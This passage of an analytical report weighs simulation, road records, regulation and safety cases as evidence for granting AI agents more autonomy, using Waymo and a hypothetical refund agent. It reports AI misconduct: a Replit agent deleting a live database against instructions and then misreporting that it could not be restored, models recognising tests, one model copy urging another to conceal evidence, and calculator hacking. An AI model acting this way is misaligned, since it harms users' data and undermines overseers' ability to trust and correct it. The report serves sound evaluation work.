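Because outsiders rarely have access to a company's conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated their predictions with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Even with the smaller error, the retailer could not tell whether its agent would make wrong payments 1% or 2% of the time. Wrong payments at either rate would be much more common than most of the misbehaviour in the study, and so easier to measure.

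### Whether a pass still means much

Simulation is useful partly because the alternatives have drawbacks. Fixed expected answers suit agents badly, as Zhou Yu also says in the podcast *Simulation Can Tell You What Your Agents are Actually Doing*, and in real trials the agents' mistakes harm people. Simulations can also be improved. OpenAI's prediction for calculator hacking was badly wrong, but because the prediction was a number, the researchers could discover the error, trace it to the software and try to correct it. An audit of simulated conversations would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

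Sceptics can reply that this success concerns a habit the model did not try to hide. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR had seen the model reason about its test environment, and OpenAI had reported attempts by one copy of the model to get another to conceal evidence. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release cannot settle whether a model has learned to avoid detection, and that outside evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

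Tests built from real conversations answer part of this objection, since a model that cannot distinguish them from real use cannot limit its good behaviour to tests. They do not help with very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. A model could also behave well almost everywhere and misbehave only when given an opportunity that no recorded conversation contains, such as access to a new tool.

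The risk that an agent will behave differently in use than in simulation is more serious when the agent could gain or damage more by doing so. If an agent issues small refunds for a retailer, a cap limits the loss from each one, and refunds are frequent enough for the retailer to compare the simulated error rate with real cases within weeks. An agent with unrestricted access to the payment system could do more harm with a single well-timed action than with years of wrong refunds, and testing it in a simulation that it recognises would offer little protection.

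The retailer can also measure whether recognising a test changes its agent's behaviour. It could run the same recorded requests twice, once unchanged and once with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called "Test User". If the agent makes fewer wrong payments when the signs are present, the retailer has reason to distrust its ordinary simulations. If the results are the same, either the signs make no difference or the agent had already recognised the unchanged version as a test.

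## What the record of deployed systems shows about earlier testing

OpenAI discovered its error about calculator hacking only because it later counted real cases. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes enough data for outsiders to make a similar check of its earlier test results against real cases.

### What Waymo does before a release

Waymo judges each new version of its driving software against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. It then uses a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, to examine whether that procedure is adequate. Waymo says its software has driven the equivalent of hundreds of human lifetimes on roads and in simulation combined. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company also runs closed-course trials and phased tests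 on public roads before it expands its service.

Waymo used one of its simulations to predict how safe its software would be. The company reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Software that doesn't speed, drink or look at a phone avoids many fatal crashes just by not making the original mistake, so the first result is less impressive than it sounds. The study also drew every case from crashes between people, so it could not reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

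### The comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The next table gives the crash counts implied by the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

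| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as error bars, without numbers. The intervals above are slightly too narrow because they treat the human crash rates as exact, and they don't account for any bias in the comparison. For example, Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police and raises the human rate to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

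Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used peer-reviewed methods and federally required crash reports, and it publishes the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison using an earlier, smaller set of miles. Its researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, and 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles of human driving, according to Collision Repair Mag.

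IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about two crashes at their average rate across the four cities.

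The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes another weakness that affects both comparisons, which is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are there to be injured. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes setting off airbags fell about as much as injury crashes.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports another objection from Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, that Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of the miles were driven by versions it no longer uses. The fleet is now large enough for three months of data to answer part of this objection. Subtracting Waymo's March 2026 totals from its June totals leaves about 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, compared with about 161 expected with human drivers. That is 83% fewer, although corrections to the earlier data could change the figure.

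The record broadly agrees with the Chandler simulations. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, from 169 to 88, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. But the simulations concerned deaths, and Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Its total is still just short of the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, which also assumes no deaths over that distance.

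### A fault that arrived with an update

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because they sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the fault to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which traces it to two features that interacted badly.

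Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no known problems until a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off.

Most of the fleet had this release by mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. The police issued 12 citations for the behaviour, which caused no collisions.

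The recall report does not describe the tests that the August release had passed, so any view of what should have caught the fault is an inference. Unit tests of the new predictions could easily have passed, because the fault lay in how another part of the software used them. A full simulation of a car waiting for a stopped school bus, run with the old release and then with the new one, would have been much more likely to catch the fault. The simulation would have needed to keep the bus stationary long enough for the car to treat the bus as an obstruction, and to count driving past it as a failure even if nobody was hit.

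The problem continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Talk1370 reported another case on 25 March.

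A simulation of the driving software alone would not have revealed the January failure, because a person gave the wrong answer. A control walkthrough might have revealed it, because a reviewer following one request for help from the car to the assistant and back would naturally ask what happens if the assistant is wrong. An integration test with a scripted "No" would then have shown whether the car acts on that answer even when its own cameras show the stop arms.

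Five human drivers passed the same bus. Education Week (2026) cites an estimate that American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer has said the company's cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, but checking it would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, and the counts of violations do not include this.

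### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in spring 2026. In April, six cars in Phoenix passed signs closing a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

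Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled the software in 3,871 cars. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when in doubt. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. According to the recall report, it began returning to freeways on 25 June, but press accounts say the service returned in late July.

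On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

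The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new cases followed earlier restrictions and corrections. To resume freeway operations, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating conditions, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The published conditions do not specify how much of that evidence may come from simulation or how many construction zones the cars must pass through safely.

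Neither the recall report nor the DMV's statement identifies the tests the repaired software had passed. Waymo presumably tested it on reconstructions of the 13 known cases. Passing those would show that the repair worked for those layouts of cones and signs, but road crews set up closures in many other ways. By the zero-failure formula, showing that a car enters fewer than 1% of construction zones would require testing it without a failure in about 300 different zones. Those zones would have to be drawn at random from the ones it will meet, so variations on the 13 cases would not be enough, even if there were thousands of them.

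### How a low crash rate can hide a serious gap

The DMV's finding is consistent with Waymo's crash comparison, which covers only surface streets and so provides no evidence about freeways. Even if the comparison had included freeways, it would not have counted the entries on Route 101, because they caused no collisions. Crash rates measure only harm that has occurred, but driving at speed through an area where people are working is dangerous even if the car hits no one.

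A dangerous situation can also be too rare to noticeably affect an average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 contains a particular hazard, and Waymo's rate of injury crashes on those miles is 50 times the average human rate. Over 271.3 million miles, this would add about five crashes to the 183 in the table and lower the overall reduction from 82.1% to 81.6%. Nobody would notice the problem by looking at the average, even though it would matter a great deal to the people who worked where the hazard occurs.

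The retailer could have the same problem. Its agent might wrongly pay only 0.5% of requests overall, yet accept nearly every forged photograph of a damaged parcel. Customers who discover that forged photographs work will also send more of them, whereas construction zones do not become more common because a car handles them badly. The retailer would therefore need to measure error rates separately for the situations that worry it most and track whether those situations are becoming more frequent.

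California's order is consistent with this pattern, since it barred Waymo from operating on freeways but not on surface streets. Three months earlier, Waymo had received approval to expand in Los Angeles and the Bay Area and to start rides in Sacramento and San Diego, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego*.

### Software agents that exceeded their authority

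Language-model agents have no public record like Waymo's. The available evidence is mostly accounts of single incidents, usually from the people affected or the people who ran the agents.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

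A control walkthrough would probably have exposed the main weakness, because a reviewer who asked what the agent could reach would have found that only a written instruction protected the live data. Once Replit had added the separation, an integration test could confirm that a scripted command to delete the live database fails. Simulation would instead have measured how often the agent disobeys an instruction to change nothing, especially late in a long session, but that matters less if the agent cannot reach the live data.

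An experiment that Anthropic ran in the spring of 2025 also failed, but with milder consequences. A Claude model managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers, and the shop lost money. Employees persuaded the model to give discounts, it sold some goods for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

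Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, had already published a simulation of a similar business, in which an earlier Claude model made more money on average than a human player. A formula based on price and other conditions determined how much the simulated customers bought, and they never asked for a discount. The real shop ran a different model with different tools, so the two results aren't a paired trial. Still, simulated customers who haggled would probably have exposed the weakness. An ordinary rule in the harness could have blocked sales below cost, and a unit test could have checked the rule.

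For both agents, the easiest safeguard to add was a limit in ordinary software. Simulation would have been most useful for showing the developers which limits they needed, since few people would think to write a rule against giving away stock before watching an agent do it.

### How much autonomy users grant

Many users extend an agent's autonomy without any formal test. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40%. The agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

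Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. On Tuan and Sanyal's scale, this is a move away from L0, based on the users' own experience.

That experience is a kind of operational testing, but it is a poor guide to rare failures. Someone who has watched 100 sessions without a disaster can conclude only that the disaster rate is below about 3% per session, even if the sessions are independent tests. People who had a bad experience may also have stopped using the agent, so the experienced group may contain too many people for whom it worked well. Watching is also little help against an action that takes a second and can't be undone, such as deleting a database or sending a payment.

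### What operating records leave out

No company has released similar fleets of driverless cars with and without simulation testing. Waymo's low crash rate therefore cannot show how much simulation contributed, because the cars also had track tests, supervised road tests, monitoring and remote assistants. Two recalls show that some faults passed every test Waymo applied, but there is no public count of the faults that simulation caught before release, so nobody can calculate an escape rate.

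The record is also selective. The IIHS researchers found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, and 10 involving Zoox, but could not calculate crash rates for either company because neither had published enough mileage data. The best public evidence therefore comes from the company most willing to publish, and that company may not be typical.

Incidents without a crash are recorded even less consistently. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, but in a city without them, a car that illegally passes a bus might go unrecorded. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after finding a media report about a single car in Atlanta. The public hears mainly about software agents' dramatic or funny failures, and seldom about how many tasks the same agents completed safely.

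A developer with access to the old software could learn more from these incidents by rerunning each one in the simulator it used before release. If the simulated car also drives between the cones, the simulator was good enough, but the test scenarios were unrepresentative because the testers had never tried that situation. If the simulated car stops, the simulator lacks fidelity, and more scenarios of the same kind would not have helped.

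The retailer could do this with every wrong payment it discovers after launch. Suppose it finds 40, and the old version of the agent makes the same mistake in simulation in 30 of them. The retailer would then know that catching those 30 required a wider range of simulated customers, while catching the other 10 required a better imitation of the customers, tools or data. Because the agent's decisions vary between runs, the retailer would have to repeat each case several times before classifying it.

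## What laws, standards and safety cases require before autonomy is extended

California's freeway order to Waymo did not specify how much of the required evidence may come from simulation. The first international rules for driverless cars require results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. They do not specify the proportions either, but a manufacturer must show why its simulator's results are credible.

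### The UN rules for driverless cars

A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules apply to systems that do all the driving in stated conditions, such as on motorways, even if a driver takes over when those conditions end.

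The UN rules on automated driving systems exist in two legal forms with the same technical core (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, probably including Japan and the members of the European Union, and these countries will recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States, China and Canada, each of which decides whether to turn it into law.

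Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had put the expected date at about a month after the vote.

To get approval, a manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities it uses to find hazards, control software changes and learn from incidents. Auditors examine this system, so they assess the company as well as the car. They might trace one near miss from the first report to the engineer who can change the software, as in a control walkthrough. The manufacturer must also test the car, argue in a safety case that it poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it after release.

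### Simulation, track and road tests together

The testing must cover ordinary driving, critical situations that call for prompt action to avoid a crash, and failures such as a broken sensor. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, goes through the relevant paragraphs of Regulation 185. A manufacturer must explain how it found and selected its scenarios, and which metrics and targets it used to decide that they cover the car's operating conditions reasonably well. Assessors then consider the combined coverage of the simulated, track and road tests. A manufacturer can simulate a sensor failure at high speed, which nobody would stage on a public road, and use a track to test braking on wet asphalt if its simulator models tyres badly.

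Road testing is one of the three kinds of testing the regulation requires, so Foretellix goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence under it. But a mileage total alone would not satisfy the paragraphs on coverage, and even complete coverage would not give a failure rate, as Zhao and colleagues pointed out.

### What a simulator has to show

A simulator's credibility is the case for trusting its results for a particular purpose. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* describes the UN rules from the viewpoint of an engineer at the simulator company rFpro. They require the manufacturer to document each toolchain (the set of programs that produce a simulated drive), including where it applies, what it assumes and what makes its results uncertain. The manufacturer must also estimate numerical errors and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results.

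The European Union had already set criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains in its own approval rules of 2022, published on EUR-Lex. Those rules divide credibility into five properties:

- **Capability:** what the simulator can model, and what risks come with relying on it.
- **Accuracy:** how closely it reproduces measurements from reality.
- **Correctness:** how sound its data and algorithms are.
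- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** how well it suits the vehicle and the conditions under assessment.

Suppose a car brakes for a dummy on a test track and stops 0.7 metres short, while the simulated car stops 1.2 metres short. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer must report and explain the half-metre difference. The difference hardly matters in simulated scenarios where the car stops five metres from a pedestrian, but it would cast doubt on every scenario where the car stops within half a metre. Neither the UN rules nor the EU rules specify how large a difference disqualifies a simulator.

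London explains that the UN rules require quality in proportion to the risk instead of a fixed level of fidelity, probably because accuracy depends so heavily on the simulator's configuration. An industry group is working on standard measures. London's employer sells highly detailed simulation, but London accepts that simpler simulators are good enough for some tasks.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five methods of assessing credibility, including the EU's, and criticises them for relying largely on what a model's maker reports about it. This is a particular weakness when parts of a simulator come from outside suppliers. A camera model and a tyre model might each come with good documentation, but the manufacturer would still need to know how their errors combine.

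Assessors can check some of this themselves. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, notes that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. The engineering association SAE has proposed guidance that would let an assessor name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and vary the ones it had tested, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulation. This would help expose a manufacturer that had tuned its software to a fixed list of scenarios.

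GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission has proposed guidance that would let assessors run their confirmatory tests virtually. If they used the manufacturer's simulator, they could find missing scenarios but not errors in the simulator, because the same errors would affect their tests. None of the guidance is settled, since it will not come up for adoption until March 2027.

### A standard with few pass marks

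The UN rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. Japan's representative made this point to the forum in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The rules' main standard is that the car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

Under the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers could interpret this standard by comparing the car with a reference driver, judging its behaviour directly, or doing both, and no approach would count as better than another. The choice can affect whether a car meets the standard. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than average drivers on surface streets, but a careful driver would not steer between the cones of a closed lane. Average drivers also include drunk and distracted ones, so beating the average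 does not show that a car is as safe as a careful driver.

Consumer Reports (2026), in comments to the American regulator NHTSA, argued that comparison with a human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. Without them, a manufacturer could choose the comparison after seeing which one its car passes. A fixed set of tests, however, would suit some vehicles badly, and developers would train their systems on them. The UN's approach lets an authority ask for evidence about the particular car and the roads it will use. But two authorities could judge the same evidence differently, and under Regulation 185 an approval from the more lenient one would also count in the other's country.

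Some gaps exist because the drafting is unfinished. In September 2026, Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Japan has asked for a discussion of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned, among other things, that it is hard to see why such a system made a decision and to reproduce its behaviour. Integration tests are also less informative for these systems, because they have fewer separate parts to connect.

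### Monitoring after release

Under the UN rules, approval is provisional in practice, because manufacturers must keep collecting evidence afterwards. They must notify authorities promptly of critical events, report significant events within a short period, and report wider trends at regular intervals. The cars must also carry equipment that records safety-related data.

Consumer Reports wants American reports to include the miles driven with the system engaged and whether a remote assistant was involved. Nobody can calculate a rate without the miles, which is why the IIHS researchers could not compare Cruise and Zoox with Waymo. If a report left out the remote assistant, the failure in which an assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus would look like a fault in the driving software alone.

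Crashes are rare, so the European Commission has also studied earlier warning signs, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of human driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well. It scored 0.883, meaning that in a random pairing of a crash with a stretch of normal driving, the distance would indicate more danger in the crash about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. However, driverless cars may get into trouble in other ways, and neither measure would show the danger when a car enters an empty construction zone.

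The Netherlands has suggested auditing how companies manage their AI, including how they control changes, so that authorities would not have to approve each updated model again. This would save much repeated work. But Waymo has extensive procedures for checking its releases, and an update still introduced the fault that made its cars drive past school buses.

### How a safety case uses each kind of test

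A safety case begins with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. The argument explains why the smaller claims together justify the larger one. Passing a test, even many times, adds to the case only if the test supports one of these claims.

For the refund agent, the main claim might be that it can pay small refunds without review and lose less money than the review would cost. Part of the case could look like this:

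| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness rejects any refund above the limit | Unit tests | A customer may split a large refund | Add up each customer's refunds and test the total |
| Every payment goes through the harness | Control walkthrough | A nightly program may pay refunds directly | List every account that can send money |
| Each approved refund is paid once | Integration tests | The connection may drop halfway | Repeat the tests with dropped connections |
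| The agent wrongly pays fewer than 1% of simulated requests | Simulation with cases drawn from real use | The judge may miss wrong payments | Have people check a sample of the runs |
| The simulated rate is close to the real one | Paired trials with people | Real customers may be more persistent | Run the agent in shadow mode |

None of these kinds of test could replace another. The last two rows separate the simulation's result from its relevance to real customers. Developers who report only the result leave out the step most likely to fail, which is showing that relevance.

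*Assurance 2.0* calls the recorded doubts defeaters. Some are reasons to think a claim is false, such as a simulated customer obtaining a split refund. Others are reasons to doubt the support for a claim, such as evidence that the judge overlooks wrong payments. The developer can answer a doubt with new evidence, change the agent, or narrow the claim, for example by excluding requests with photographs. If a doubt remains, someone with authority has to accept it openly, and the record should show who did so and why.

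*Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) sets out a method in which confidence in a claim grows as the developer removes reasons to doubt it. The developer reports how many of the identified doubts have been removed. Eight out of ten does not mean an 80% probability that the claim is true, because the two remaining doubts may be the serious ones and the count leaves out any doubts that no one has thought of. A case with no recorded doubts is therefore less convincing than one that records 50 and answers most of them.

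The people who write a safety case usually want approval, which is a reason for someone else to look for reasons to doubt it. Consumer Reports warned that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". In the United States, manufacturers mainly certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts when it finds a defect. Under Regulation 185, an authority reviews the safety case before the car goes on sale.

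### Koopman's objection to miles and simulation alone

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was the principal author of UL 4600, an American standard on safety cases for autonomous products. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black collected faults they had seen in real safety cases, including cases that relied on road testing or simulation.

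Developers often drive a car until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. This works well for common faults but poorly when most of the risk comes from a great many rare ones. Suppose a car has 10,000 weaknesses, each of which causes a failure once in 10 million miles, so that the car fails every 1,000 miles. After the developer fixes 100 of them, it still fails about every 1,010 miles.

Simulation can produce far more miles than road testing, but only in situations that a person or program has put into the simulator. *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2018) therefore proposes testing in layers, with each more realistic layer mainly checking the assumptions and simplifications of the layer below. On this view, road testing is meant to find where the simulator and the list of scenarios are wrong, and a surprise on the road is a reason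 to doubt the whole list as well as to add another scenario to it.

Developers reply that their cases combine several kinds of evidence. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) describes separate layers for the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its operation in service, and a continuing process for updating the case. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, published a framework in 2021 with separate arguments that a vehicle drives well, fails safely and resists misuse. Developers can also point out that they have to rely partly on simulation, because they cannot collect hundreds of millions of driverless miles before they are allowed to operate without a driver.

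These replies answer the charge that developers only count miles, but they do not show how much each layer contributes. Outsiders cannot work that out because the companies have published the structure of their safety cases but not all of the evidence. Koopman's criticism still applies to public safety claims that consist only of a number of simulated or real miles.

### Military systems and trading algorithms

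The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends extensive simulation for military robots, vehicles and aircraft, along with assurance cases, adversarial testing, and monitors that can intervene while the system operates. The guidebook is advisory, and it excludes business systems that do not act physically, such as a refund agent.

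Its approach to mixing evidence is still useful. In military usage, "live" testing involves real people and real equipment, "virtual" testing puts real people in simulated equipment, and "constructive" testing simulates both. Testers can combine them, for example by flying a real drone against simulated aircraft. If the drone does well in a full simulation but badly in this mixed test, the simulation probably models the drone poorly. The retailer could run a similar mixed test by having employees argue with its agent while the payment system remained a copy.

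The binding requirements are in other documents, which the guidebook explains. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and further testing after changes to check that safety features still work. Under Instruction 5000.61, a simulator needs accreditation, an official decision that it is acceptable for a specific purpose. A simulator accredited for navigation would need a new decision before anyone used its results as evidence about identifying targets.

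Financial regulators give simulation a smaller role. The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, requires an investment firm to test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from the one it trades in. The firm must check that the algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly markets and keeps working in stressed markets. A person designated by senior management must authorise its release.

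Before that release, the firm must set limits on how many financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and the number of markets it uses. The firm must also be able to cancel its outstanding orders immediately. These limits protect the firm and the market against faults the tests missed. They matter more in trading than in driving because a trading firm has no equivalent of a test track. No copy of a market includes other traders' real reactions to the algorithm's orders.

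The few numbers in RTS 6 concern capacity. In a yearly stress test, a firm's systems must cope with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It sets no permitted rate of bad trading decisions. For the refund agent, similar limits might allow at most 50 unreviewed payments a day. If each wrong payment loses $120, the agent could lose no more than $6,000 a day, even if it got every payment wrong. The retailer would know this without running any simulations, provided it had tested the cap.

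### A pass mark for software agents

Rules for cars, weapons and trading algorithms combine simulation with other evidence or with limits. The trust certificate that Tuan and Sanyal propose for business agents depends much more on the simulation's result than those rules do. An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios would receive approval. One that passes 80% to just under 95% would need human review, and one that passes less than 80% would fail.

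The certificate applies to one version of the agent and one operating envelope, which defines the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the safety properties that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and the level of autonomy. A program generates the test scenarios from a description of the industry's rules and measures. Each regulation gets at least one scenario where the agent should apply it and one where it should detect a violation, with extra scenarios on either side of any numerical limit. Other scenarios test business calculations or try to trick the agent.

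These features would improve on much current practice. An operator could reject an agent whose certificate was for an earlier version. Test cases on either side of a limit can expose a wrong figure in an agent's instructions. A common format would let a buyer see what the seller had tested.

But the 95% is a pass rate on chosen scenarios, so it does not bound the failure rate in use. A rule that matters once a year can get as many scenarios as one that matters a hundred times a day. Suppose the retailer's test contains 90 ordinary requests and 10 attempted frauds. An agent that handled every ordinary request correctly but paid out on half the frauds would score 95% and be approved.

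A pass rate means little without the number of runs. Even if the retailer drew the 100 scenarios at random from real requests, 95 passes would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

A failure rate of 5% may also be far too high. If the agent wrongly paid 5% of 10,000 requests a month, it would make 500 wrong payments and cost the retailer $60,000. Under the present arrangement, the reviewer would stop 400 of them, and the review and the remaining 100 payments would together cost $27,000. The approved agent would therefore cost the retailer an extra $33,000 a month. But 5% might be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies for staff to edit.

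A single pass mark also fits badly with the paper's definition of the envelope, under which a run complies only if every step respects every safety property. One of the paper's examples is that an agent must always verify a customer's identity before it opens an account's records. An agent that skipped this check in one scenario out of 20 could still reach 95%. Developers would do better to enforce such rules in the harness, require agents to pass every test of them, and set a separate limit for tolerable mistakes based on the harm each one causes.

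### Auditors for AI developers

Reuters reported in December 2026 that companies developing the most capable models, namely Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month under a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before the standards exist. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

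An audit can add assurance without new tests, because evidence is more credible once someone independent has checked it. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran the tests it reported, recorded the failures and tested the version it released. These checks do not show whether the tests predict how a model behaves in use. An auditor who checked only that a company had followed its own procedures could pass a company whose models recognise nearly every test as a test.

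The retailer would benefit only indirectly. An audit of the company that developed its agent's model would not cover the retailer's own prompt, tools, limits or data. The retailer would have to commission its own independent check of the identity rule or the simulated customers.

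## Deciding whether the evidence justifies more autonomy

The retailer has to decide for itself whether its staff can stop reviewing small refunds, because no auditor or regulator will tell it. To decide, it has to express both the cost of the review and the evidence about the agent in money per month.

### The break-even error rate

The review costs $15,000 for a month's 10,000 requests and stops 80% of wrong payments, which would cost $120 each. If the agent would wrongly pay a share *p* of requests, dropping the review adds monthly losses of:

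10,000 × *p* × 80% × $120 = $960,000 × *p*

The retailer breaks even when *p* is about 1.56%, or 156 wrong payments a month, because these losses then equal the $15,000 saved. Dropping the review saves money only below that rate. The break-even rate is the same if only small refunds go unreviewed.

Suppose the agent has passed its conventional tests, and someone has carefully rechecked 100 of its live decisions and found no wrong payments. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is 2.95%, so the extra losses could be as high as $28,300 a month. This evidence does not justify dropping the review. The recheck has to be more careful than the ordinary review, because the bound would be about 3.7% if only the ordinary reviewer had looked at the 100 decisions.

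### Adding the simulation

The retailer now simulates 3,000 requests drawn to match real use, and the agent makes no wrong payments. This bounds its error rate at 0.1% for requests the simulator can produce. Staff also pick 3,000 past requests at random from company records and find that the simulator could have produced every one, so it misses fewer than 0.1% of real requests. Even if the agent failed on all of those, its overall error rate would be at most about 0.2%, which means extra losses of $1,900 a month. The retailer would save at least $13,100 a month, which changes the decision.

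Both bounds hold with at least 90% confidence, compared with 95% for the live cases alone. A retailer that wants 95% confidence overall can calculate each bound at 97.5%, which raises the combined bound to about 0.25% and the losses to $2,400.

The next table keeps the 3,000 clean simulated runs and varies the number of past requests that staff check.

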